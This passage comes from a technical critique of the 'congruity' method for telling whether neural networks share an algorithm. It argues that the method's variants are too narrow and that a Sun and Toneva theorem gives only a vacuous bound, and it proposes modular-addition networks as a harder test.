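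Researchers also have to choose a level of abstraction. Sun and Toneva prove that if any level is allowed, two networks with the same outputs always share a description, because both fit a one-step algorithm that maps input directly to output. In their method, the permitted alterations set the level. Altering only unused heads preserves almost every detail of the computation, while allowing any change that keeps the output would put insertion sort and merge sort in the same family. Congruity doesn't identify the shared algorithm, so it can be hard to tell which level a high score refers to.

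### Does congruity escape the problem of many representations?

A network's hidden layers can change greatly while its function stays the same, so a large distance between two networks' representations need not mean that they use different algorithms. Comparing families of networks could solve this problem in principle. If each network's family contained every network that follows the same algorithm, two networks with the same algorithm would have the same family, however different their representations were.

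The variants in the indirect-object experiment fall far short of this. Altering unused heads leaves the important activations mostly unchanged, so each family of variants stays close to its original network. If two trained networks used the same algorithm but had differently arranged hidden layers, their families could remain far apart. Low congruity is therefore weak evidence of different algorithms unless the variants also cover the ways the important activations could change.

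Sun and Toneva's theorems don't close this gap. One of them gives a minimum distance between two algorithms, based on the distance $d$ between the networks' representations:

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{d - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{L + 1}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the algorithms' families, $\Delta$ bounds the difference between the networks' outputs, and $L$ bounds how much a small change in a circuit can alter the representation. The theory assumes that linear maps can recover every layer from the output, and the output from every layer, with errors of at most $\delta_1$ in one network and $\delta_2$ in the other.

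Under the same assumption, Sun and Toneva also prove that $d$ is never larger than $\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$. The numerator is therefore never positive, so the theorem's lower bound on $\varepsilon$ is zero or negative, and any distance satisfies it. The assumption also excludes the difficult cases, because a layer that the output almost determines can't hold much information that doesn't affect the output, and such layers can't be arranged very differently in two networks with the same outputs.

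The evidence for congruity therefore comes from the experiments. They show that it can distinguish networks built to follow different algorithms, but they do not yet show that it can recognise the same algorithm in networks that learned it independently. The small networks trained on modular addition would allow a harder test, because researchers already know much of what they compute and can train many of them from different seeds.
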